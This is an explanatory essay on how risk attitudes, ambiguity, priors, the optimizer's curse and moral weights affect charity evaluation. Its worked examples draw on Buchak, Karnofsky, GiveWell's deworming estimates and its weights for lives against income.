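The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (2023), holds that a rational person may give more weight than expected value does to how things go if they go badly. In her formula, the donor lists the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and starts with the value of the worst. She then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

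Risk-weighted value = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here u is the value of an outcome and p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r squares them, unlikely improvements count for much less, and the donor avoids risk.

Consider two donors who agree on every probability and value for charities A and B. Charity A offers a 90% chance of saving at least two lives and a 40% chance of saving three more. Charity B offers a 50% chance of saving at least five and a 30% chance of saving five more. A donor who uses the plain probabilities scores A at 3 and B at 4, as before. A donor who squares them gets:

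- Charity A: (0.9² × 2) + (0.4² × 3) = 2.1
- Charity B: (0.5² × 5) + (0.3² × 5) = 1.7

She chooses A.

The drawback is that her choices violate independence. If she can either save three lives for certain or take a 75% chance of saving five, she chooses the certain three, which score 3 against 2.8. Suppose a coin is tossed after she chooses. Heads saves ten lives whatever she chose, and her choice counts only on tails. The certain option now scores 4.75 and the gamble 5.08, so she switches, although the coin has not altered anything she can affect. Defenders of independence see this as a mistake. Buchak thinks it is reasonable to care about the gamble as a whole, and the coin toss halves the chance that nobody is saved.

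Risk avoidance can justify splitting even a small gift. In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 to give to two charities, D and E, and each $100 does one or two units of good. If each charity has an even chance of doing two units per $100, the expected total is 3 units however she divides the money. Suppose she avoids risk by squaring the probability of reaching at least each total above the minimum of 2. Giving everything to D then scores 2.5. Splitting scores 2.63 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if exactly one charity will do two units per $100, because the total is then certain. If both charities will do equally well, splitting also scores 2.5. In the first two cases, she would still split if E were slightly worse than D on average.

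Buchak's result depends on the example's assumption that the rest of the world carries no risk. If it does, a cautious donor may have reason to concentrate her gift on a charity that protects people against an existing danger. If other donors have already put much more into D than into E, she can balance the total by giving everything to E. And if the world is uncertain enough, the charity with the higher expected value can be the better choice for her too, because giving to it makes the world at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness. For these reasons Buchak thinks splitting makes more sense for people who act together, or who focus on one problem, than for an individual who looks at the whole world.

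### Unknown probabilities

Donors often do not know the probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, illustrate this with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It differs from avoiding risk, because a bet on the first urn is just as much a gamble.

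One way to model a donor's dislike of uncertain probabilities is to calculate the expected value under the most pessimistic and most optimistic probabilities, then take a weighted average that leans towards the pessimistic end. Suppose the chance that Charity B saves ten lives could be anything from 20% to 60%, so its expected value is between 2 and 6 lives. A donor who puts 80% of the weight on the low figure scores B at 2.8, just below A's 3, and chooses A.

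Ambiguity aversion justifies splitting in fewer cases than risk avoidance does. It does so only if the unknown probabilities are linked, so that bad news about one charity is good news about the other. Suppose two research programmes rest on rival theories of a disease, and the donor knows that one has a 25% chance of being the better kind and the other a 75% chance, but not which is which. In Buchak's example, giving $200 to either programme has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units, while giving $100 to each has an expected value of exactly 3. If the probabilities are unrelated, the split is as ambiguous as a single gift.

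### One's own difference and the good

Greaves and colleagues think that most appeals to risk in charitable giving confuse reducing the risk that your own donation makes no difference with reducing risk in the world. They describe a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 for either the Against Malaria Foundation or a deworming charity, and who thinks there is a 50% chance that each does no good in the long run. Splitting the money lowers the chance that his giving achieves nothing from 50% to about 25%, but doesn't necessarily make the world any safer. *On not diversifying charity* makes the same point about fraud, arguing that splitting makes sense for a donor who cares how many lives she saves, but not for one who cares how many people die.

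These aims can lead to different choices. Suppose that, without the donor, a coin toss leaves the world with 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. The donor's first option adds 10 units either way, leaving the world with 20 on heads or 10 on tails. Her second option adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, leaving it with 10 or 25. The second option is better for the world, because both options give an even chance of 10 units, but the other possible outcome is 25 under the second and 20 under the first. A donor who scores each option by the average square root of her own contribution gives the first 3.2 and the second 2.5, so she chooses the first, even though it is worse for the world.

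The same preference can lead groups to worse outcomes. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If each man dislikes risk to his own contribution, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both chose the risky project, they would save four lives for certain and do no harm. Greaves and colleagues construct a similar case for ambiguity, with bets on opposite colours in the same urn.

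They conclude that such preferences do not express pure benevolence, but do not call them wrong, since a person may reasonably want a meaningful life as well as a better world. Their argument does not apply to a donor who dislikes risk to the world as a whole. Snowden rejects that kind of risk aversion too. He thinks that people may avoid risk to their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Buchak leaves open whether donors should adopt their own attitude to risk or that of the people they help. Many people dislike risk, so either choice would often lead to caution. If beneficiaries would rather have a smaller and safer benefit, it is hard to see why a donor's duty to them requires a riskier choice.

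### Tiny chances of enormous value

Maximising expected value seems least plausible when a tiny probability is attached to a huge result. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets and prevent one death for certain, or fund research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research however small the chance. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any modest certain good and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This takes the probability as given. The puzzle known as Pascal's mugging raises the separate question of whether to believe it.

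The theorem's four conditions do not require anyone to accept the infinite version. Continuity implies that if the chance is small enough, the donor would rather save the one life. But if value grows without limit as the number of happy lives increases, then for any chance, however small, a large enough finite number of lives would still make the gamble better than saving the one life.

Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time, then for one worth 100 years with a chance 99.9% as high, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10 to the power of 50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every swap. But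 anyone who stops must at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timid. The only other option is to deny transitivity, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

A ceiling on value is the most natural way to be timid. If no number of extra happy years can be worth more than a certain amount, the later swaps are bad deals. But with a ceiling on the value of the whole world, what a good life adds today depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. A donor's choice of charity might then depend on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt. Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. If the cut-off is one in a million, a chance of saving a billion lives is worth about a thousand lives when it is slightly above the cut-off and nothing when it is slightly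 below.

Wilkinson considers these consequences worse than fanaticism. He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Christian Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that nobody can satisfy the intuition in full generality. But recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however slight, to any finite good, so every option in their paradox is hard to accept.

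Donors choosing between nets and therapy can mostly ignore this problem, but it matters when one option is to prevent human extinction. A $1,000 gift may have only a minute chance of preventing it, though the risk of extinction may not be small. Greaves and colleagues point out that donors who ignore such gifts are again considering only their own contribution. If a million donors each have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and these chances add up, together they have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

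Risk aversion does not favour nets here either. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, a 10% chance of a triumph worth 100, and otherwise a result worth 0. Buchak compares three programmes that each add one unit of expected value. One slightly improves the ordinary result, one cuts the chance of catastrophe by a percentage point, and one raises the chance of triumph by the same amount. For a donor who squares probabilities, the ordinary improvement is worth 1.0, preventing catastrophe 1.8 and seeking triumph 0.2. Only ambiguity aversion favours the ordinary improvement over both others, because the chances of catastrophe and triumph are so poorly known.

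### Benefits that arrive in lumps

The one-charity argument assumes that benefits rise smoothly with money. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that this is true of bed nets but false of many campaigns for social change. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the practice ended within a generation. Convincing the first families did little good, or even harmed their daughters' marriage prospects, while convincing the family that tipped the balance did an enormous amount of good.

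Evaluators often estimate what the next dollar will do from what past dollars did. If a campaign has a tipping point, this method gives a figure near zero until the campaign succeeds, no matter how good the campaign is. In 2019, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears coined the term "hidden zero problem" for a related worry about gifts that have no effect at the margin.

The usual answer is that the effects of gifts average out across thresholds. Suppose a charity orders $6 nets in batches of 10,000. Nearly every $6 gift changes nothing, but one in 10,000 completes a batch and triggers an order for 10,000 nets. A donor who does not know how full the current batch is therefore buys one net in expectation, the same as if the charity ordered nets one at a time. Thresholds are not a problem for expected value as long as the donor can estimate her chance of crossing one.

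Côté and Steuwer doubt that she can. A water plant is manageable because engineers know what it costs to build. Nobody knows how many families must abandon a harmful custom before the rest follow, and one country's experience may be a poor guide to another's. They accept that a donor who dislikes ambiguity may prefer nets for this reason, but they don't think donors are required to share that attitude. They also worry that if everyone avoided ambiguity, causes such as liberty and justice would always lose out. They conclude that donors may reasonably choose either kind of charity.

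A lack of information cannot support that conclusion by itself, since a rough estimate can still heavily favour one side. Imagine a campaign against child marriage that has spent $10 million without success. A donor believes that it will succeed once its total spending reaches some threshold, and that success would spare 50,000 girls. Before the campaign began, she thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere up to $20 million. Past results suggest a return of zero, but on her beliefs the threshold must now lie between $10 million and $20 million. An extra $10 therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, and the expected cost is $200 per girl. If she had allowed for a threshold of up to $100 million, the expected cost would be $1,800. If she had kept the $20 million limit but started with only an even chance that the campaign could work at all, it would be $600. The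 campaign's record so far would be little help in choosing among these figures.

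## Rough evidence: priors, the optimizer's curse and deworming

In the child marriage example, the expected cost per girl depended on the donor's prior, which is what the donor believed before the campaign began. Priors matter most when the evidence is rough, and they are one reason calculators who accept the same trials can still disagree about a charity.

### Adjusting a rough estimate

*Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell in 2011, compares two restaurants. One has three reviews that average five stars, and the other has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, although the first has the higher average.

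BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. By that method, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 and the old one scores (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70. Using ten is a judgment call. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number, and that after it switched to ten, little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of its list.

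Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general formula. Amodei assumed that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best guess is then an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

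Adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose a donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone gives her an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and the posterior mean is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, its variance is 100, so the estimate gets a hundredth of the prior's weight and the posterior mean is about 0.1.

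| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Someone who cuts every doubtful estimate by the same 80% or 90% will therefore get most of them wrong, because the right cut depends on how rough the estimate is and how narrow the prior is. Under the formula, independent evidence reduces the cut. Four independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 2, are together as precise as one estimate with an error of 1, so they raise the answer from 2, for a single estimate, to 5.

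Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula mechanically. A prior for a deworming charity could be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody knows these averages. He preferred to rely on intuition and say so openly.

### Pascal's mugging and the shape of the prior

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he does not get it. However unlikely it is that he can do this, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value. Discounting the threat by 99.99% does not help, because he can add more zeros to the number.

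Karnofsky thought the formula solved the problem. If a claimed value X has so little evidence behind it that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, the error has a standard deviation of about X. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. The formula therefore supports his view that a more spectacular figure can count against a claim.

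The weak point is the assumption that the prior is a bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, points out that under this prior a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. A donor with such a prior has all but ruled out extreme results before seeing any evidence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on similar grounds to the example with an estimate of 10 and an error of 1. The prior and the estimate hardly overlap, so a sensible person would conclude that one of them is wrong rather than settle on 5, which neither supports.

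The reply gives an example with a different kind of prior. A donor thinks an invention has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. She commissions an analysis that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives one of the three answers at random. The analysis is four times as likely to give 100 if that is the true value as if it is not. If it does give 100, her expected value rises only to 0.54, much as Karnofsky would advise. But if the 0.01% outcome were worth 100,000 instead, her expected value would be 10.5 before the analysis and about 40 after an analysis that gave 100,000.

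A spectacular claim should therefore count for less only if the donor's prior probability falls faster than the claimed value rises. It does under a bell curve, but may not under a prior with a fatter tail. Karnofsky thought his conclusions also held when the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve, which allows far more extreme results. According to the 2013 reply, many reasonable priors justify large cuts, but probably not large enough to rule out charities that work to prevent human extinction. Its example is surveys for dangerous asteroids, which cost about $100 million and removed an extinction risk of about one in a million this century. That is about one expected life saved per $10,000 among people alive today, and far more value if future generations count.

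Most comparisons between health charities do not involve such extreme claims, so the exact shape of the tail matters less. Their main difficulty is that evaluators compare many options and fund the ones that look best.

### The optimizer's curse

A donor who picks the best-looking charity faces a problem similar to what economists call the winner's curse, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bid often comes from a firm that has underestimated its costs, so the winner tends to lose money. Similarly, each charity's estimate may be right on average, but the highest is more likely than the others to be too high.

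James Smith and Robert Winkler, who were at Duke University's business school, named the problem in 2006. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that are off by a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will on average be 0.85, so someone who picks it will be disappointed by that much. The curse weakens as the true values move apart:

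| Gap between one option's true value and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in their simulation had made the problem look smaller, and for a gap of 1 the original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22.

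If all the estimates are equally rough, the curse does not change which option a donor should choose, because every estimate should shrink towards the prior by the same proportion and the order stays the same. The curse affects the choice when some estimates are rougher than others, as the blogger titotal shows in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects average zero lives saved per $1 million, with a standard deviation of 100. Half are "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half are "speculative", with errors of 200 lives. The speculative charities are no better on average.

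On those assumptions, the expected results for the best-looking charity of each kind are:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Lives it appears to save | 194 | 388 |
| Lives it really saves | 155 | 78 |
| Share of the estimate to keep | 80% | 20% |

A donor who takes the highest estimate picks a speculative charity 93% of the time, and about 70% of her choices between the two finalists are wrong. Suppose she first multiplies each estimate by the share in the last row, which is the weight Amodei's formula gives it. She then picks the grounded charity 90% of the time and is right 75% of the time. For the grounded charities, the share is 100² ÷ (100² + 50²), or 0.8.

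Real evaluators do not know how widely the true effects of charities vary, or how large their own errors are. Their estimates also share errors. If GiveWell overestimates how many Ugandan children die of malaria, it overrates every malaria programme in Uganda, which distorts the ranking less than unrelated errors would.

### Whether GiveWell already corrects for it

Noah Haber shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its models. His entry, *GiveWell's uncertainty problem*, argued that GiveWell's method favours uncertain programmes and, overall, worse ones. Haber proposed simulating each programme's result, as GiveWell later did for nets, and ranking programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th, which a programme has an 80% chance of beating. This rule would rank a programme with a best estimate of 12 times cash and a 20th percentile of 9 above one with a best estimate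 of 18 and a 20th percentile of 6.

GiveWell replied that it already discounts its inputs where the evidence is weak. It takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, cuts the measured effect of vitamin A supplements by 26%, and cuts the measured effect of deworming on income by 87%. Using a low percentile as well would count the same doubts twice. GiveWell would rather adjust inputs than final results, because its staff have a better sense of how much a deworming pill might raise someone's income than of how many times better than cash a deworming programme might be.

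The reply is right that an estimate needs no further correction for having come out on top if it already combines the evidence with a sensible prior. Using a low percentile would also penalise a programme whose value is uncertain even after a perfect adjustment. That is risk aversion, a choice of decision rule that does not make the estimate more accurate.

But the reply holds only if GiveWell has discounted everything that needs it, and GiveWell found cases where it had not. It estimated mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide by averaging each country's laboratory tests, although results within one country can range from 0% to 100%. As a result, it cut the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, and may have sent too little money to Chad. For vaccines, it used modelled data in which rotavirus causes 36% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in Bauchi,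 Nigeria, but only 2% in Bihar, India. A trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine cut severe stomach illness by 54%.

titotal also doubts that the discounts fully deal with the problem, since GiveWell seems to judge each programme separately and ignore the effect of choosing among them. That worry is justified only if the discounts are too small for the more uncertain programmes. Nobody can easily check whether they are, because nobody observes the true effects.

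A reader named Karthik raised a different objection to Haber's essay, arguing that the curse does little harm if the best charities are far ahead of the rest. Suppose true values follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A charity at the 95th percentile is then worth 3.5 and one at the 99th is worth 4.5, so a modest error can reverse their order. If instead the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve around 0 with the same standard deviation, the two charities are worth about 12 and 33. Haber answered that the proposed rule does not assume a bell curve. Karthik's objection is also weaker for GiveWell than it looks, because GiveWell's estimates are products of many inputs and their errors grow with the estimates. An error by a factor of three would hide the gap between 12 and 33.

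A former GiveWell analyst, Christian Smith, doubted anyone could make such corrections formally. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he agreed that a prior would solve the problem for an organisation with a long record of its estimates and their results, but philanthropists seldom have one. When he tried to put a probability on scientists emulating a human brain within his lifetime, he thought of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and compromised on one in 1,000. He did not think calculations should treat such a number like the odds of a coin toss. He also thought Karnofsky's gut feeling was not really a prior, since anyone who could describe their prior could do the calculation.

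Smith recommended judging a charity with several different models, asking experts who think differently, and funding work whose results donors can observe. This is good advice, but donors still need a prior. A donor who makes no adjustment in effect assumes that every level of effectiveness was equally likely beforehand, which few people believe about charities.

GiveWell still ranks programmes by its best estimates. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, later confirmed that GiveWell would publish a range for each final result but would not base decisions on the range.

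### Simulating GiveWell's models

Several outsiders have run simulations of GiveWell's models. An early one covered eight charities and assumed that every input was uncertain by about 20% either way. Even that much uncertainty sometimes changed the order of the charities. Inputs that affected only one or a few charities mattered most, because a change in a shared input, such as the value of extra income, moves many estimates together. Two of the most influential inputs were the adjustments for the intensity of worm infections among children treated by two deworming charities. Because the inputs are not all equally well known, the analysis shows how the models work but not how uncertain GiveWell should be.

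Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours on a more realistic version in 2022, with separate ranges for each input. Their ranking matched GiveWell's, with Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, first. They also calculated the value of knowing each charity's true cost-effectiveness. In each simulation they picked the charity that turned out best, averaged the results, and compared that average with the value of always choosing Helen Keller International. Perfect knowledge would be worth at most 11.3% of GiveWell's budget. Real research only reduces uncertainty, so they suggested spending about a tenth of that amount on research, or 1.1% of the budget.

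On these figures, a donor who picks the wrong charity from GiveWell's list loses fairly little on average. But the three researchers did not adjust for the optimizer's curse, and they say they treated very long tails and large chances of negative results as mistakes to fix. Both choices could make the charities' effects look more certain than they are.

Tanae Rao then added a prior, in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. The prior was a bell curve with a mean of 0.01 units of value per dollar, about three times the value of cash, and a standard deviation of half that. New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents to have their children vaccinated, fell from second place to fourth. The ranking depended on how much of the estimated uncertainty Rao included. With an eighth of it, the order did not change. With a quarter, New Incentives was third, and with half or more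 it was fourth.

The result also depends on the prior. A charity ten times as good as cash is nearly five standard deviations above Rao's mean, so under this prior most of GiveWell's top charities would be almost impossibly good. Rao acknowledged that a bell curve was probably the wrong shape, and no longer endorses every argument in the post.

### Deworming: one experiment and a prior

Deworming is the clearest case of calculators using the same evidence but producing different estimates of a program's value. Mass treatment reduces worm infections, but few infected children die or become severely ill. As the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* notes, GiveWell therefore values deworming mainly for the possibility that treated children earn more as adults.

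Almost all the evidence for that comes from one experiment. In the late 1990s, Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a programme in western Kenya that introduced deworming to some schools earlier than others. Treated children attended school more often. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute, attendance also rose among untreated children in the same schools and in schools nearby. This is plausible because worms spread through human waste, so treating some children protects others. Researchers surveyed the participants between ten and twenty years later. Pooling three rounds of surveys, GiveWell calculates that treatment raised income by about 10%. The evidence is statistically weak. If treatment had no effect, chance would still produce a difference in earnings at least as large as the one observed about 30% of the time, and a difference in consumption at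 least as large about 6% of the time.

In 2015, the *International Journal of Epidemiology* published two reanalyses of the original study. Correcting errors in the original calculations greatly weakened the evidence that attendance rose in nearby schools. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, updated its deworming review at the same time. The review covered 45 trials and found few health benefits and very little reliable evidence about school attendance. One trial of a million Indian children found hardly any effect on health. GiveWell concluded in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015) that none of this changed its overall assessment, and it continued to recommend a deworming charity.

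Epidemiologists and economists disagree about which evidence should count. Someone who starts from the 45 trials will expect pills that barely improve health to do little for income, while someone who starts from the Kenyan experiment can answer that most of those trials never measured adult income. Both could be right if the benefits depend on how badly children are infected. Infection was unusually severe during the Kenyan study, partly because of flooding and heavy rain from El Niño, so GiveWell lowers its estimate for every current programme to match local infection rates.

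GiveWell's largest adjustment is the 87% discount. Before looking at the Kenyan results, its staff would have expected deworming to raise income by about 1%. The trial found about 10%, and GiveWell's best guess combining the two is 1.4%. GiveWell says its prior is so strong because nobody has repeated the long-term result elsewhere, and because 10% seems too much for a treatment that had only small effects on things like years of schooling. In *Deworming replicability adjustment*, a GiveWell staff member checked the figure by estimating how much income should rise given deworming's effects on nutrition, cognition and schooling.

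GiveWell reached 1.4% informally, but Amodei's formula shows what it implies. Suppose that the trial's standard error is 5 percentage points, which fits the weak statistical results. A prior of 1% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points then gives GiveWell's answer. Other priors, which a reasonable person might hold, give quite different ones:

| Expected gain in income before the trial | Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate after the trial |
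|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 points | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.1 points | 0.9% |
| 1% | 2 points | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3 points | 3.4% |

The highest of these is more than three times the lowest, although everyone in the table accepts the same trial. GiveWell's own entries for the share of the effect to keep also varied in an older version of its model, from 7% to 25%, though most were 11%. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWells numbers* (2025) lists the discount among its doubts because it is subjective. Any alternative is subjective too, including taking the 10% at face value.

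### Whether the benefit fades

Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute raised another problem in 2022. GiveWell assumed that the gain in income stays constant for 40 years, but the gain shrank from one survey to the next. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in earnings was 0.234 in the first survey round that GiveWell uses, then 0.069 and 0.039. The gain in consumption fell from 0.30 to 0.09 between two rounds.

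If the earnings gain really fell sixfold over about ten years and kept falling at that rate, the lifetime gain would be about half that from a constant gain of 0.109, with future income discounted at 4% a year. GiveWell had read the same numbers as three noisy measurements of one steady effect. The estimate from each survey round was too uncertain to show which reading was right. GiveWell's prior favoured a steady effect, while the institute gave more weight to the observed decline.

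GiveWell partly accepted the criticism. In its account of the 2022 contest, it said it expected to lower its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, a change it thought would have affected $2 million to $8 million of its funding. It also paid the institute $20,000 for the work, which had helped to inspire the contest.

Deworming charities once had the three highest estimates among GiveWell's top charities, even after the discount, and the best of them scored about three times as high as the Against Malaria Foundation. In 2022, GiveWell began to require a high degree of confidence in a top charity's impact, and its top charities no longer include any that focus on deworming. Its All Grants Fund, which accepts riskier grants with high expected value, can still support deworming. A confidence requirement can therefore remove a programme from a list without anyone concluding that its expected value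 is low.

### What new data could settle

More data could largely settle disagreements about infection rates, because health workers can measure how many children have worms in the places where charities work today. More surveys of the Kenyan participants would show whether their gains are still shrinking, and each round would make it easier to test GiveWell's assumption that the gains stay steady for 40 years.

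The size of the original effect is much harder to settle. If researchers repeated the Kenyan experiment at the same scale and again found a 10% gain, the estimate would rise only from 1.4% to 1.8% under the prior that reproduces GiveWell's answer. If they found no gain, it would fall to 1.35%. The trials would need to be about twenty times as large as the original to count as much as that prior, and the results would take decades to arrive. The same repeat experiment would change the estimate more for a donor whose prior has a standard deviation of 3 points. Her estimate would rise from 3.4% to 4.8% after a second positive result and fall to 2.7% after a null one.

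In the meantime, that donor values the income gains from deworming at about 2.4 times GiveWell's figure. If GiveWell rated a programme at 4 times its cash benchmark, below its threshold of 6, she would rate it above 9.

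## Disagreement about values: lives against incomes

Two evaluators could agree exactly on how much deworming raises adult income and still disagree about whether to fund it, because the same money could save children's lives instead. To choose, they have to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a life.

GiveWell's July 2025 post *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives a rough example in which $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a condition that causes pain and makes walking difficult) for eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. A donor who picks the malaria programme over cash is implicitly treating a child's life as worth at least 7.5 years of doubled consumption, and picking cash implies a lower figure.

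A moral weight is such a judgement written as a number. Under GiveWell's current weights, the cash gift is worth 15 units, the malaria gift about 232 and the clubfoot gift about 240. Even if benefits to neighbours and other gains tripled the value of the cash gift, it would still rank last unless a child's life were valued at less than about 22 years of doubled consumption. The malaria and clubfoot gifts are so close that a slightly different weight for disability, or for a child's death, could reverse their order.

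### How GiveWell's weights changed

GiveWell at first tried to avoid choosing any weights. Its *Cost-effectiveness is in the eye of the beholder* (2008) listed eight definitions of value, including DALYs averted, adult lives saved and cases of extreme suffering prevented, and proposed looking for the best programmes under several of them. One donor might prefer to save a child's life for $200, and another to spend $450 repairing a fistula, a childbirth injury that often leaves women ostracised. A reader named Ron Noble pointed out that a donor may care about several of the eight, and one charity may do several kinds of good, so the donor still needs a way to weigh them against each other.

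By 2017, GiveWell was asking its staff for their own weights and relying on the median result. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the GiveWell researcher James Snowden for a podcast, reported that the staff's answers varied fourfold and that many staff valued preventing an adult's death more than a young child's. Snowden multiplied the years of life a person would lose by a factor for that person's ability to think and make plans, and concluded that the worst age to die was about eight. In early 2019, the staff's weights were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for an adult's.

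GiveWell had two worries about this method. Its staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights could change sharply whenever staff joined or left. In 2019 it paid for a survey in Ghana and Kenya, whose respondents put more value on saving lives, especially young children's, than the staff did. GiveWell then raised both weights to 100, which for each age group lies between the staff's weight and the survey's lowest estimate. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains that other arguments for valuing health more highly also influenced the change, that many people would find it reasonable to treat all deaths equally, and that the round number was meant to show how imprecise the weights were.

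GiveWell next wanted to distinguish between ages more finely, above all between newborns and older infants, but the 2019 survey could not help with that. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths averted at different ages, but not to compare lives with income. It gave donors' views 60% of the weight, years of life lost 30%, and Snowden's own figures, which were close to the staff median, 10% (GiveWell 2020). It then scaled the results so that the values for averting a malaria death under five and one at a later age still averaged 100, which gave 117 for the younger group and 83 for the older. A year later, newer data on the ages at which people die of malaria lowered the figure for the older group to 73.

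The resulting curve, according to GiveWell (2025), starts at 84 for a newborn, reaches 127 for children aged one to four and 134 for those aged five to nine, and falls to 86 at forty and 12 after eighty. (The 116 in the estimate for nets is an average over the ages at which young children die of malaria.)

GiveWell values averting a year of disability at 2.3 units times a score for the disability's severity. It got 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death at each age from ten upwards by the years of life remaining, then averaging the results. Correcting 100 cases of clubfoot, at a severity of 0.237 and for 50 years each, is therefore worth about 2,725 units. Anyone who lowers the weight for deaths and keeps this method also lowers the weight for disability.

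GiveWell writes, "We do not believe our current approach is satisfactory," explaining that it grew out of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments and has no clear rationale. This criticism is fair, since the trade-off between lives and income still rests on the round number from 2019, and the differences in value between ages come mostly from 70 donors.

### When the weight decides the recommendation

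Suppose two programmes cost the same. One averts the deaths of 100 one-year-olds and has no other effect. The other doubles the consumption of 8,000 people for a year. At 127 units per life, the first is worth 12,700 units and the second 8,000, so the health programme ranks higher. The ranking reverses if a child's life is worth less than 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 units. At the early-2019 weight of 48, the health programme is worth only 4,800 units and ranks below the income programme, even though the evidence about both programmes is the same.

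An income programme this good is not absurd. If averting a death costs $5,000, each programme costs $500,000, and 8,000 units is almost five times the value of giving away that sum in cash, by GiveWell's benchmark.

Most health programmes do more than avert deaths, however, which makes the ranking less sensitive to the weight. In GiveWell's estimate for nets in Uganda, higher income in later life added about 63 units for every young child's death averted. If the same held in the example, the health programme would gain 6,300 units, and the break-even weight would fall from 80 to 17. The evidence for those income gains, which includes an old study of malaria eradication, is weak. For a donor who doubts it, the break-even weight is closer to 80, and the ranking depends more on her moral weights.

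In an example from GiveWell, doubling the value it places on income would raise a life-saving programme from 10 times cash to about 12, because children who survive malaria tend to earn more as adults. It would also raise an income programme from 6 to 12. The example is simplified, since the value of cash itself would change too, but it shows that doubling one contested number can close a large gap between two programmes.

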